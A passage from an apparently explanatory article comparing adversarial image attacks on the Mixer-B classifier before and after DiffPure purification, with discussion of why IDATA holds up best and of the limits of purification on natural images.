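| Attack | Success before DiffPure | Success after DiffPure |
|---|---|---|
| DI-FGSM, norm-bounded | 100% | 47.6% |
| PI-FGSM, norm-bounded | 100% | 58.5% |
| Colourisation attack of Bhattad and colleagues | 100% | 60.8% |
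| DiffAttack | 83.1% | 69.2% |
| ACA | 92.5% | 76.7% |
| DiffAdvMAP, another diffusion attack | 98.9% | 86.5% |
| IDATA | 96.4% | 89.6% |

IDATA lost the least against this purifier and three others. Its restriction to coarse structure may explain this, because moderate noise destroys fine detail first. Pan and colleagues did not test purification on images made without that restriction, so the cause remains uncertain.

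The success rates after purification overstate what the attacks achieved. Mixer-B mislabels 17.5% of the photographs before any attack, and purification can also introduce errors, which the study did not measure on unaltered images. However, none of these attacks took the purifier into account, and an attacker who included it in the search could probably do better. Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2020 that defences often fail once an attack targets them directly.

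Purification also cannot correct errors on natural images, however good the denoising. It can undo a change that makes an image unnatural, but a real photograph of a shark on sand is already natural. A perfect purifier would return the photograph unchanged, and the classifier would still misclassify it.
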